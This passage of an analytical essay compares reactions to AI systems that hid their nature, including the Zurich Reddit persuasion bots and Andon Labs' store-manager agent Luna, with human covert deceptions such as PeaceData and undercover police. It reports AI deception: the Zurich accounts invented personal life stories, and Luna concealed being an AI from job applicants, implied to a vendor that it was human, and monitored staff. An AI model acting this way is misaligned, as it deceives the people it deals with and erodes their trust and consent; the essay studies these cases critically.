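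Two other versions of the Zurich experiment would have shown more clearly how much of the anger was about AI. In the first, the researchers would have paid students to post the same false life stories after profiling the same people. Nearly all of the ethicists' complaints would still have applied, as would Reddit's and the moderators' complaint about impersonation. Gilbert would have had less reason to worry, and members couldn't have said that AI had tainted their forum. In the second, the researchers would have posted openly labelled AI comments with the moderators' permission, so any remaining anger would have been at AI.

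Members of r/changemyview learned in a single announcement that some of their opponents were AIs, that the life stories those AIs told were false, and that researchers had profiled and experimented on members without asking. Someone who called this "violating" could have been reacting to any of these things.

Comparisons with earlier scandals don't show whether people were more upset because the deceiver was an AI. Fiesler told The Atlantic that Facebook's emotional-contagion study had upset people less, and that this experiment "felt a lot more personal". Bartlett suggested that being duped by a chatbot is worse than being fooled by human researchers. But Facebook hadn't invented a rape survivor to win an argument, and if a person had done so, it would surely have felt personal too.

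I suspect the lack of consent and the false identities caused most of the anger, because nearly every group complained about them and both complaints would apply even if people had written the comments. Forum users seem to have minded the AI itself more than the lawyers and ethicists did, which makes sense because the users had gone there to talk with other people.

### What happened afterwards

The paper remains unpublished, and the researchers said they had permanently stopped using the data. They withdrew public access to the draft, but Retraction Watch had already downloaded a copy. The moderators had feared that publication would encourage others to run similar experiments. Since the main results had already appeared in the press, withholding the paper mostly prevented other researchers from checking those results properly.

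Reddit banned the accounts and removed the AI's comments. It didn't disclose its legal demands, and no lawsuit seems to have followed. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling, but she had not opened a formal investigation. She first had to establish whether the university or the individual researchers were responsible.

Within days of the apology, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced tighter checks to keep out human-like bots, using outside verification services, as Gülen reports in *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify* (2025). Reddit later introduced an "[App]" tag for approved bots, according to CyberInsider's *Reddit to crack down on AI bots while protecting user anonymity*, and began asking suspicious accounts to prove that a human ran them. Reddit had other good reasons to take these later measures,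 so the experiment may have had little to do with them. The forum had little need for a new rule, since it already had one that the researchers had broken.

Much less is known about what members did. There are no published figures on how many left, posted less or became quicker to accuse each other of being bots, or on how many of the 137 deltas people wanted to take back.

Readers of Retraction Watch disagreed about whether it should matter who wrote a persuasive comment. One argued that the words had their effect whoever wrote them, and that everyone on the forum used a pseudonym anyway. Another said that being open to persuasion online depended on feeling that you were talking to a real person.

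Both could be right about different comments. An argument about teachers' pay is equally strong whether a person or an AI wrote it, so a poster who found it convincing has little reason to withdraw the delta. But a poster who changed their mind about surrogacy because a surrogate mother described her own experience has lost that evidence, because the surrogate mother did not exist. Jaidka and Ahmed found some personal claim of this kind in more than four in ten of the comments.

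## Cases of AI employers and AI authors

People who dealt with Luna, an AI agent that ran a gift shop in San Francisco, put in more time and work than the members of r/changemyview, who spent a few minutes arguing with each of the Zurich accounts. They interviewed with Luna for jobs, worked months of shifts or painted a wall for it. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how well AI systems do real work, built Luna on Anthropic's Claude models, gave it a budget of $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

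### Job interviews with the camera off

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed around 20 people over Google Meet with its camera off, according to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* It told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. When someone at Andon Labs asked why, Luna said mentioning it in the advert "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, lists this among the notable problems with Luna's behaviour.

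Luna didn't tell applicants that an AI ran the shop, and had the same incentive to keep quiet as people who use AI at work. But anyone who took the job would have found out almost at once, because a chalkboard outside read "First AI run store!!!" to attract customers.

Unlike the AI in the romance-scam study, Luna answered truthfully when the subject came up. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) recounts that when one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Luna was less honest with suppliers. It told one art vendor that it would be happy to come by the studio, which implied that it was a person.

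Several applicants were wary of being interviewed by an AI, but it's unclear exactly how many of the roughly 20 interviews this involved. Felix Johnson, who became the store lead, was wary from the start because he had seen so many AI scams on Indeed. After the interview he was impressed, but also "a little jarred and very surprised" that an AI had hired him.

Johnson took the job anyway. According to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a Bloomberg report, he persuaded Luna to raise the pay from $21 to $24 an hour and wanted the experience of dealing with vendors. He also worried about AI's energy use and its effect on society. Later in April, he told Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, that working with Luna had been "as good as it can be".

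Johnson seems to have known about the AI by the end of his interview. Those calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, so he had lost very little by then, and he could still turn the job down.

### The mural painter

The painter of the shop's mural found out later and less pleasantly that Luna was an AI. Luna had contacted several local businesses through Yelp, sent them a picture of a smiling moon face, and picked one. The painter, who asked NBC News not to name them, said the experience "felt a bit like a scam" and was never straightforward until they confronted Luna. They called the situation "a bit demoralizing and depressing", but they finished the mural.

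The painter suspected that Luna was an AI, and Luna confirmed it when challenged. The painter had several complaints, only some of them about dealing with a machine. They normally enjoy getting to know the owners of local businesses and putting something of them into the work, but Luna had no life story to paint. They also avoid using AI, partly for environmental reasons, and had ended up working for one.

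The painter also objected to the people behind Luna. The painter didn't want to do publicity for Andon Labs, the AI company or the investors, and thought they were running experiments on the city for their own benefit. The same objection would have applied if Andon Labs had hired a human manager and kept quiet about the shop's purpose. The painter learned about the hidden AI and the hidden sponsor at the same time, so we can't tell from the painter's words which was worse. But like the participants who blamed a company for its biased algorithm, the painter directed most of the criticism at the deployer.

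The painter's one fear about Luna itself was that it might retaliate against someone who opposed AI, which is why the painter stayed anonymous. Few people fear this from a scheduling program, which suggests that an AI that negotiates by email can seem to have motives of its own even after people know it is an AI.

An OECD incident entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), treats Luna's lies and its surveillance of staff as harms that had already happened, not just risks. Luna monitored staff through still images from a security camera, and it tightened the rules on phones after seeing an employee use one during a quiet hour. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told NBC News that this felt "dystopian". Johnson was calmer and said that having an AI watch him was "not that bad, at least not yet".

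### The dismissal and the staff

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, and said that as far as it knew no AI boss had done this before. The dismissal seems to have happened in July. By then the staff had worked for Luna for months, so they were reacting to an employer they already knew was an AI.

The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna had written a handbook that called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but it had lost track of the document and kept telling the employee not to worry. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and recommended a verbal warning, because no earlier formal step was on file (Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes the message).

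An Andon Labs staff member replied that there had already been several conversations about lateness, and asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this reply. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026) reports that Petersson admitted to Time that this was "a leading question". Humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

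The shop had given a different impression. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on the shop's website, said that Luna could "technically" fire people, and that if the shop failed, the failure would be Luna's own rather than the work of "engineers pulling levers behind a curtain". But a person played a fairly large part in the dismissal. People who read the headlines about an AI boss and later saw the logs learned that a human was more involved than they had thought, which was the opposite of the painter's discovery.

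Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Its launch post said that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone, "for now" (quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). People at Andon Labs also deal with personnel problems, such as what to pay staff when Luna unexpectedly cancels their shifts. Employees can therefore take grievances to a human employer, which may partly explain why they were fairly calm about Luna.

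One part-time employee was nearly indifferent. Days after the announcement, he told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, because he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more bothered that Luna wasn't making the shop any money.

Felix Carson, another employee, was gloomier. He agreed that a human manager would have acted sooner, but he told Time that being managed by an AI was "nauseating" and that he was there because he needed the work, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. He hoped that AI managers would not become common. Yet in September he was calling Luna a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off, in an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*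 (2026). He also ignored some of its requests, and said that it was almost as though he ran the shop alongside an AI with a checklist. (Carson may be the Felix Johnson of the April reports under another surname.)

These statements are compatible, because someone can find one AI boss easy to work for and still hate the thought of a world full of them. Carson also said he stayed for the wages, so an employee's decision to stay is weak evidence that they approve of having an AI boss.

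The dismissed employee, who had the most reason to be angry, has remained anonymous, and most public information about the case comes from Andon Labs and former colleagues. The lab also stands to gain from attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the shop a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing, but concedes that it may foreshadow what will happen at ordinary businesses. By December, KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* was reporting advocates' warnings about an age of "robo-bosses".

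Staff at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm mocked their AI manager, Mona. After it placed orders such as 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, the baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" to show customers its strangest purchases (Willison, 2026). They probably would not have done this to a human manager who was likely to walk in.

### A condolence email

Luna's employees received wages in return for tolerating an AI, but a message of sympathy offers its readers only sympathy. In February 2023, three days after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students about the shooting and the need to look after one another. A line in small type at the bottom credited ChatGPT.

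The student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler, reported the email, and students were furious. One student, whose sister attended Michigan State, called the use of ChatGPT disgusting. An associate dean apologised the next day for "poor judgment", and two administrators stepped back from their duties in the office while the college investigated. Students can't easily stop receiving email from their own college, so their reaction couldn't show up as a change in audience size.

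The office disclosed the AI in the message itself, as Koko had, but only at the end, when people had already read the condolences as the work of a person. The text was unobjectionable, and no one had lost any money. The students were angry because the office had apparently not taken the trouble to write to them itself, and that effort was most of the point of sending condolences.

The AI may have caused more anger in this case than a hidden human writer would have. University leaders often sign statements drafted by a communications office, and students who learned of this would probably not have minded much, since a human drafter would at least have had to think about the shooting for an hour.

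### A journalist who did not exist

"Margaux Blanchard" was the byline of a freelance journalist whose articles appeared in at least six publications, including Wired and Business Insider. The deception came to light after Jacob Furedi, an editor at the magazine Dispatch, doubted a pitch about a former mining town in Colorado that had supposedly become a secretive training ground for death investigators. He could find no sign that the town existed, and the writer could not supply evidence. The trade publication Press Gazette revealed the affair in August 2025, so most of the editors who had published Blanchard learned about it from a third party.

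Wired and Business Insider deleted articles they had published under the name Blanchard. The Wired feature, about couples who married inside the video game Minecraft, quoted a wedding officiant whom nobody could trace. Wired's editors had grown suspicious when the writer would not use the normal payment system, but two AI detectors had classified the text as probably human. The magazine then published an embarrassed account of its mistakes, admitting that the piece had not been properly fact-checked. Business Insider later took down dozens of essays that had appeared under other suspicious names.

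Blanchard's articles were deleted, so it isn't known whether readers would have minded enough to stop reading. The editors had more to lose, because they had put their publications' names to stories about people who apparently did not exist. They would have had to delete those stories whether a person or an AI had made them up. The New Republic dismissed Stephen Glass in 1998 for the same offence, which he committed without AI. AI now lets a fraudster produce plausible features with so little effort that they can try many editors at once, which also makes life harder for honest freelancers whom no editor has met.

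### Musicians who did not exist

The Velvet Sundown, a supposed four-man rock band, appeared on Spotify in June 2025. Listeners noticed that the members had left no trace online and that their photographs looked artificial, and the streaming service Deezer flagged the music as AI-generated. An account in the band's name angrily denied it. A man claiming to be the band's spokesman told Rolling Stone that the band was a hoax, then admitted that he had no connection with it and had been hoaxing the magazine. In early July the band's Spotify page described it as a "synthetic music project" made with AI under human direction.

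Meanwhile the band's audience grew, from about half a million monthly listeners on Spotify at the end of June to more than a million in early July. The growth shows that exposure didn't ruin the band, but not that the original listeners were happy to have been fooled. Spotify counts everyone who has played at least one track in the past 28 days, including people who listened once out of curiosity. If 200,000 of the original listeners had left in disgust and 700,000 curious people had arrived, the total would still have doubled to a million.

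In January 2026, a folk-pop song by an unknown singer called Jacub topped Spotify's Swedish chart, with around five million streams. The journalist Emanuel Karlsten found that the people who had registered the song were connected to a Danish music company, and that some worked in its AI department. The producers replied that experienced songwriters had put time and feeling into the song and had used AI as a tool, including for the voice.

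The Swedish recording industry's trade body barred the song from the official national chart under a rule against songs that are mainly AI-generated, though people could still stream it. The trade body represents record companies, whose artists compete with Jacub for places on the chart. A listener who liked the song lost only a belief about the singer. That belief probably mattered to some listeners, because the song was about heartbreak, and readers in Raj and colleagues' experiments found stories less authentic when they were labeled as AI-generated.

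### Why some people minded more than others

This section includes these cases because the reactions differ, so they can suggest explanations but can't be used to measure anything. The people journalists quote are also likely to have stronger feelings than the rest. In these cases, the angriest people mostly thought they had some relationship with the other party. The Vanderbilt students expected care from their own college, and the painter expected to get to know a client. Most of The Velvet Sundown's listeners, by contrast, had probably never wondered who was in the band.

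Whether people had given money or work also seems to matter, though less clearly. The painter had put in work, and the editors had put in time and risked their publications' reputations. But the Vanderbilt students had given nothing and were at least as angry as the others. Payment can also hide a grievance, because somebody who needs the money will finish the mural or turn up for the next shift whatever they think of the client.

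A person's values appear to affect what the discovery means to them. Most diners would hardly mind learning that a soup contained beef stock, but it would matter a great deal to a vegetarian. The painter was in a similar position, because they made a point of avoiding AI and Andon Labs had in effect decided for them whether to deal with it.

Values can't be the whole explanation, because Felix Johnson shared the painter's concern about the environment and still took the job. He may have held the view less strongly, but he also learned that he was dealing with an AI while he could still say no. He negotiated a raise and later started a programme to show local artists' paintings in the shop. The painter had been dealing with Luna for some time before finding out. If Luna had said it was an AI in its first message, the painter would probably have turned the job down, and would have had much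 less to be angry about.

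## Cases in which the hidden party was a human sponsor

The painter of Andon Market's mural discovered a hidden AI and a hidden sponsor at the same time. In five other scandals the deceivers were human, so these cases give some idea of how angry people get when no AI has posed as a person. In each, the people deceived had roughly the same role as those in one of the AI cases. In all five, they found out afterwards, mostly because a third party exposed the deception.

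### Journalists who wrote for PeaceData

On 1 September 2020, more than twenty freelance journalists learned that they had been writing for a Russian influence operation (Wanless and Walters, 2020, *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine*). They had thought that PeaceData, the site they wrote for, was a non-profit news site. Facebook, acting on a tip from the FBI, linked PeaceData to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian group that interfered in the 2016 US election. PeaceData denied the link.

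The editors who commissioned the articles didn't exist either, and AI had generated their profile pictures. Graphika's *IRA Again* notes that this was the first time the firm had seen accounts linked to the agency use such pictures. But people presumably wrote the emails, which contained obvious grammatical mistakes. When one writer took offence at an editor's words, he was told that the editor was Romanian.

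Most of the writers who spoke publicly were fairly calm. Jack Delaney lost his restaurant job in the pandemic and wrote three articles for $100 each. In CNN's *How an American who lost his job due to Covid-19 got roped* (2020), he says he was "more mad" at himself than at Vladimir Putin or Russia. An anonymous writer quoted in Business Insider's *A Twitter DM and the promise of money* (2020) also blamed himself more than the operation, though he may be one of the writers who later gave their names.

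Colin Munro Wood, who wrote for the site without pay, wasn't shocked by the news, which explained why his editors had asked him to cut a passage tying Donald Trump to the economic elite. He stood by his articles but was upset that Russia had used him as a pawn, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. Laura Walters, co-author of the account above, had written for PeaceData about Chinese interference in New Zealand. She told Deguara, a reporter for Stuff, that the affair was "quite sinister" but also "a funny dinner party story".

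The writers may have reacted calmly partly because they had mostly written what they believed, and could go on believing it. They also seem to have dealt with their editors only online, and the operation appears to have done little damage. Wanless and Walters looked up 323 PeaceData articles and found that 96% had fewer than 100 shares on social media.

The six writers interviewed for Reuters' *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign* worried mainly about their careers, and some asked to remain anonymous for fear of professional repercussions.

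The mural painter, by contrast, mostly criticised Andon Labs. The journalists may have blamed themselves because checking sources is part of their job and they had missed the significance of some clues. The anonymous writer had noticed that two editors looked like twins, and Walters had noticed that PeaceData sometimes got its own web address wrong. Andon Labs was also in the painter's own city and had to answer reporters' questions, whereas a freelancer angry with the Internet Research Agency can't expect an apology.

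### People in Facebook's experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) described the experiment behind Facebook's 2014 scandal. Some users' news feeds showed a higher share of positive posts, some a higher share of negative posts, and some fewer emotional posts of any kind. These users' own posts then became very slightly more positive or negative to match.

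The users saw real posts by their friends, so nobody had lied to them about who was speaking. But Facebook had hidden that researchers were influencing which posts users saw. Users learned this from the published paper and news coverage about two years after the experiment.

*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) cites a poll of Guardian readers in which 61% were surprised by Facebook's emotional contagion study, 84% had lost trust in Facebook and 66% were considering closing their accounts. If everyone answered the first two questions, at least 23% (84 minus 61) had lost trust without being surprised. Readers who answer such polls probably feel more strongly than most, and many who considered closing their accounts may not have done so.

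To find out what had bothered people, Hallinan and colleagues read 2,790 comments under 20 news articles. The commenters disagreed with each other about almost everything:

- Some objected to any experiment on a site they used to keep up with family and friends. One pointed out that lab rats at least "get paid in chow".
- Others were alarmed that Facebook could manipulate emotions, and imagined it swaying elections or driving depressed users to suicide.
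- A third group, many of whom didn't use Facebook, was not surprised at all and blamed the users for being naive.
- The rest saw ordinary product testing and no cause for complaint.

Hallinan and colleagues didn't report how many comments fell into each group. Angry commenters mostly blamed Facebook or its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and rarely distinguished the company from the academics who had worked with it.

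Some commenters were upset to learn that an algorithm selected their posts at all, regardless of the experiment. The case is an imperfect example of purely human deception because part of what these commenters discovered was the use of software.

Users also couldn't find out whether Facebook had altered their own feeds. One of the researchers received hundreds of emails, many asking about this. Facebook and the lead author apologised, and the journal's editor published a statement of concern about consent. Facebook later introduced a review process for its research.

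As in the Zurich experiment, people complained about consent and manipulation, but Facebook had used no false identities.

### Readers of "A Gay Girl in Damascus"

In the spring of 2011, thousands of people followed a blog by Amina Arraf, supposedly a Syrian American lesbian living through the uprising in Damascus. Then a post announced that the secret police had kidnapped her, and readers began to campaign for her release.

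Journalists could find nobody who had met Amina. Even Sandra Bagaria, a Montreal woman who thought she was in a relationship with Amina, knew her only through hundreds of emails, according to OutSmart. Online investigators traced the blogger to Edinburgh University and to a house in Georgia that belonged to Tom MacMaster, a married American student, who confessed in June.

+972 Magazine's *“Gay Girl in Damascus” comes out as Tom MacMaster, Istanbul* reproduces MacMaster's apology, in which he wrote that the facts on the blog were true and that he did not believe he had harmed anyone. Gay activists in Syria were furious. Sami Hamwi wrote in *Syria* that he had started investigating Amina's arrest and could have put himself in grave danger by asking about someone who didn't exist. On the same page, another activist, Daniel Nassar, said the attention had forced him to hide his sexuality online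 again. His family had fought with him about it, and his friends had asked whom to call if he disappeared. He wrote that he would sue MacMaster if he lived in a country where he could.

The blog's Western readers had less to lose, but Naharnet reports that some who had campaigned for Amina's release were also angry. *The Gay Girl in Damascus Hoax*, a book about the affair, argues that educated, politically engaged Westerners were especially vulnerable to the story because it fitted their ideas about the Middle East.

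A Lebanese blogger quoted in International Business Times UK's *A Gay Girl in Damascus is a hoax* feared that readers wouldn't care if the government kidnapped her or him, because they might suspect "another Amina". Global Voices' *Syria* (2011) reports similar worries about the credibility of Arab bloggers. Members of r/changemyview had a similar worry about each other after the Zurich experiment.

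People blamed MacMaster directly, but he wrote the posts himself and had no known sponsor, so the case can't show how people divide blame between a writer and a sponsor. The activists' most serious complaints were about danger rather than authorship, and they would have been in just as much danger if MacMaster had generated the posts with an AI. By contrast, the work published in the AI era under the name of a fictitious journalist, "Margaux Blanchard", was about weddings in Minecraft and put nobody at risk of arrest.

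### Members of the National Student Association

The United States National Student Association had branches on about 400 campuses, according to The American Prospect. Its delegates often told foreign student unions that it took no government money. In early 1967 the magazine Ramparts revealed that the CIA had been secretly funding the association.

That August the association's president, W. Eugene Groves, told members that CIA funding had totaled more than $3.3 million since 1952 and had at one point made up 91% of the budget, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ties With CIA Got NSA Deferments*.

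Some of the association's leaders had known, and the CIA called them "witting". Karen Paget, then married to a former student leader, became one of them in October 1965. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Covert Action 5* (2015), she was taken to a safe house at night and manipulated into signing a security oath before she heard the secret. Breaking it could have meant 20 years in prison. So people like Paget learned what they had joined only after they were legally barred from telling anyone.

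The Daily Beast's *Was I a CIA Spy?* reports that Gloria Steinem, later a leading feminist, knew who was paying when she took part in Soviet-run youth festivals, and said afterwards that she would do it again. Philip Sherburne, the association's president in 1965–66, also knew, but came to question the operation. In March 1966 he broke his oath and told Michael Wood, the association's development director, who had known nothing about it. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Spying on Students* describes Wood as astounded. Wood exposed the funding, as Bunk's *When the CIA Duped College Students* recounts.

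The "unwitting" members had reason to resent their own colleagues as well as the CIA. But whether someone was told could also depend on luck. ZNetwork's *The CIA's Student Activism Phase* recounts how its writer never made it into a CIA front group, though he had "tried hard enough".

It isn't clear how angry ordinary members were. In February 1967 the Harvard Crimson judged that the scandal had discredited the association's most important characteristic, its independence. But based on the first week's reaction, the paper thought American students might forgive the association.

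Accounts of the CIA's control also differ. Groves said the agency's headquarters held the real power, though he also listed favours it had done the association, such as helping some people avoid the draft. According to a declassified CIA history in the National Archives, the agency monitored the association's political statements mainly to make sure they didn't reduce its influence abroad. The CIA had an obvious interest in describing its role as modest. Warner, a CIA historian, says the agency's support for such groups ended with the scandal.

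The AI case nearest to this one is probably the Vanderbilt condolence email, in which students learned that ChatGPT had helped write a message from their own college, but even that case is not much like it. A closer match would be a trade union whose members discovered that an AI had been secretly setting its policies for years.

### Women in relationships with undercover police

From 1968 to 2008 the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police, sent officers to live among political activists under false names. A campaign group cited in The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* says officers from the force tricked at least 60 women into relationships. A public inquiry began hearing evidence in 2020 and finished its open hearings on the squad in September 2026.

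The relationships varied greatly in length. In a witness statement to the Undercover Policing Inquiry (2021), a woman says her relationship with an officer she knew as Vince Miller lasted up to a couple of months. Another witness, known as Alison, spent five years with "Mark Cassidy", who was really Mark Jenner, a married officer with children. He lived in her flat and came to her family's weddings and Passover meals.

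In 1997 Alison found an early clue, a bank card in the name of "M Jenner". Her partner told her he had bought it from a man in a pub. The BBC's *United Kingdom* (2025) reports that she believed him and cut it up. Participants in the week-long messaging study also accepted ordinary excuses for strange behaviour, but Alison had been living with her partner for about a year.

A woman known as Jacqui had a son with "Bob Robinson", the cover name of a police officer, Bob Lambert. He disappeared in 1987, when the boy was about two. Almost 25 years later, on 14 June 2012, she saw his picture in a newspaper. Activists had exposed Lambert eight months earlier, but the police had not contacted her. *UCPI* (2025), by Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, gives a long account of her evidence.

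Jacqui described the discovery as "a big boot coming down from heaven and just destroying everything". It also made her doubt her memories. For years she believed she had taken part in a raid on an animal laboratory, until Lambert told her after 2012 that he had kept her away from it. She now accepts that she confused it with something else. When the inquiry's lawyer asked whether Lambert had influenced her memory of when they first met, she said he "still influences me".

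Jacqui also felt guilty. She suspected she had given Lambert information that helped send other activists to prison. He had also persuaded her to shun a gentle, vulnerable friend by telling her the man was an informer. At the hearing she apologised to the activists. She feared she had helped to hurt people she cared about, whereas the PeaceData writers blamed themselves for being careless with their own work.

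Several women's main complaint was about consent to sex. The Justice Gap's *Campaigner describes ‘profound violation’ and deception by undercover officer* reports that a woman known as Monica called her six-month relationship with the officer Jim Boyling "state rape", and that she would never have slept with a serving police officer. Jacqui said she felt "raped by the state", according to Bella Caledonia's *Spycops 2024*, because she had not consented to sleeping with Bob Lambert and didn't know who he was.

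Both phrases put the blame on the state, but the women also blamed the officers. *Spycops* (Foot, 2026) reports that when the inquiry's chairman asked Helen Steel why John Dines had spent two years in a relationship with her, she answered that he enjoyed the power and exploiting her for sex. She was also angry with the police for putting her and her family under surveillance on a trip to New Zealand to look for him. Senior officers later authorised about £2.5 million to move him to Australia, according to International Business Times UK's *Undercover Officer Who Posed as Helen Steel's Boyfriend Was Living Nearby*.

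Alison thought Jenner wanted sexual gratification, and that his managers had either covered up the relationship or been "entirely incompetent". Jacqui was very angry with Lambert, but she had talked to him many times since 2012 and still believed some of what he told her. She was furious with the police for failing to warn her and for trying to have her son's legal claim thrown out.

The police could have told some of the women much earlier. In an internal report, probably written in 2014 or 2015, they acknowledged that several possible victims didn't know their former partner had been an officer, but chose not to tell them, according to The Justice Gap. In December 2025 the force apologised again, calling the relationships "abusive, deceitful, manipulative and wrong".

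These witnesses may be angrier than the women who stayed silent, or may have more reason to testify. Another woman whom Lambert deceived took no legal action and did not take part in the inquiry. Jacqui said she wouldn't have done so either if her son hadn't wanted to be reunited with his father.

### The pairs side by side

The table pairs each case with the AI case that it most resembles.

| Role | Hidden AI case | Hidden human case | Main complaint | Target of blame | Lasting consequence |
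|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research subject | Zurich experiment | Facebook's study | AI: no consent, false identities. Human: no consent, manipulation | AI: researchers and university. Human: Facebook | AI: paper unpublished. Human: Facebook reviews its research |
| Hired worker | Andon Market's mural painter | PeaceData's writers | AI: concealment, unwanted work for an AI. Human: serving Russia unknowingly | AI: Andon Labs. Human: mostly themselves | AI: none known. Human: more caution, fears for careers |
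| Reader | "Margaux Blanchard" | "A Gay Girl in Damascus" | AI: invented people. Human: danger to real activists | AI: partly the editors' own checks. Human: MacMaster | AI: deleted articles. Human: activists in hiding, doubts about real bloggers |
| Member of an organisation | Vanderbilt email | National Student Association | AI: lack of care. Human: false claim to independence | AI: administrators. Human: the CIA and the association | AI: an apology. Human: end of CIA funding |
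| Intimate partner | Week-long messaging study | Women deceived by police | AI: loss of a friend, in one comment. Human: sex without real consent, years of lies | AI: nobody, in that comment. Human: officers and police | AI: not measured. Human: trauma, lawsuits, a public inquiry |

The pairs don't consistently show which kind of deception people mind more. The painter seems to have been angrier with Andon Labs than most of the PeaceData writers were with Russia. But the women whom the police deceived were far angrier than the participant who couldn't believe a new friend wasn't real. Both differences have obvious explanations that don't involve AI.

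The last pair is the worst match. Alison's relationship lasted five years, and the messaging study lasted about a week. The study's participants had agreed to take part in research, their conversations were platonic, and none of them shared a home or raised a child with the other party. An AI that deceived someone for five years might also leave them unable to trust their own memories, but none of the AI cases comes close to testing this.

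Two of the hidden sponsors, the police and the CIA, were also parts of a democratic state, which people fund through their taxes and expect to protect them. Part of the anger at them was about the abuse of state power. Andon Labs had no such power, and the Internet Research Agency had never owed American or British journalists any protection.

The human cases have had more time to produce lasting consequences. Jacqui gave evidence 12 years after her discovery, while the participant in the messaging study commented right after the reveal. Over the years, some people calm down and others find new reasons to be angry, as Steel did when she learned about the surveillance in New Zealand.

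The cases are more informative about blame. The deceived women blamed the officers a great deal, but they didn't excuse the police force that had sponsored them. In the AI cases, people mostly blamed the deployer and rarely the AI. PeaceData's editors were more like an AI than an undercover officer in this respect, because once the writers learned that the names and faces were false, they had no known person to be angry with. Delaney had known "Alex Lacusta", who recruited him, only through messages and a generated photo.
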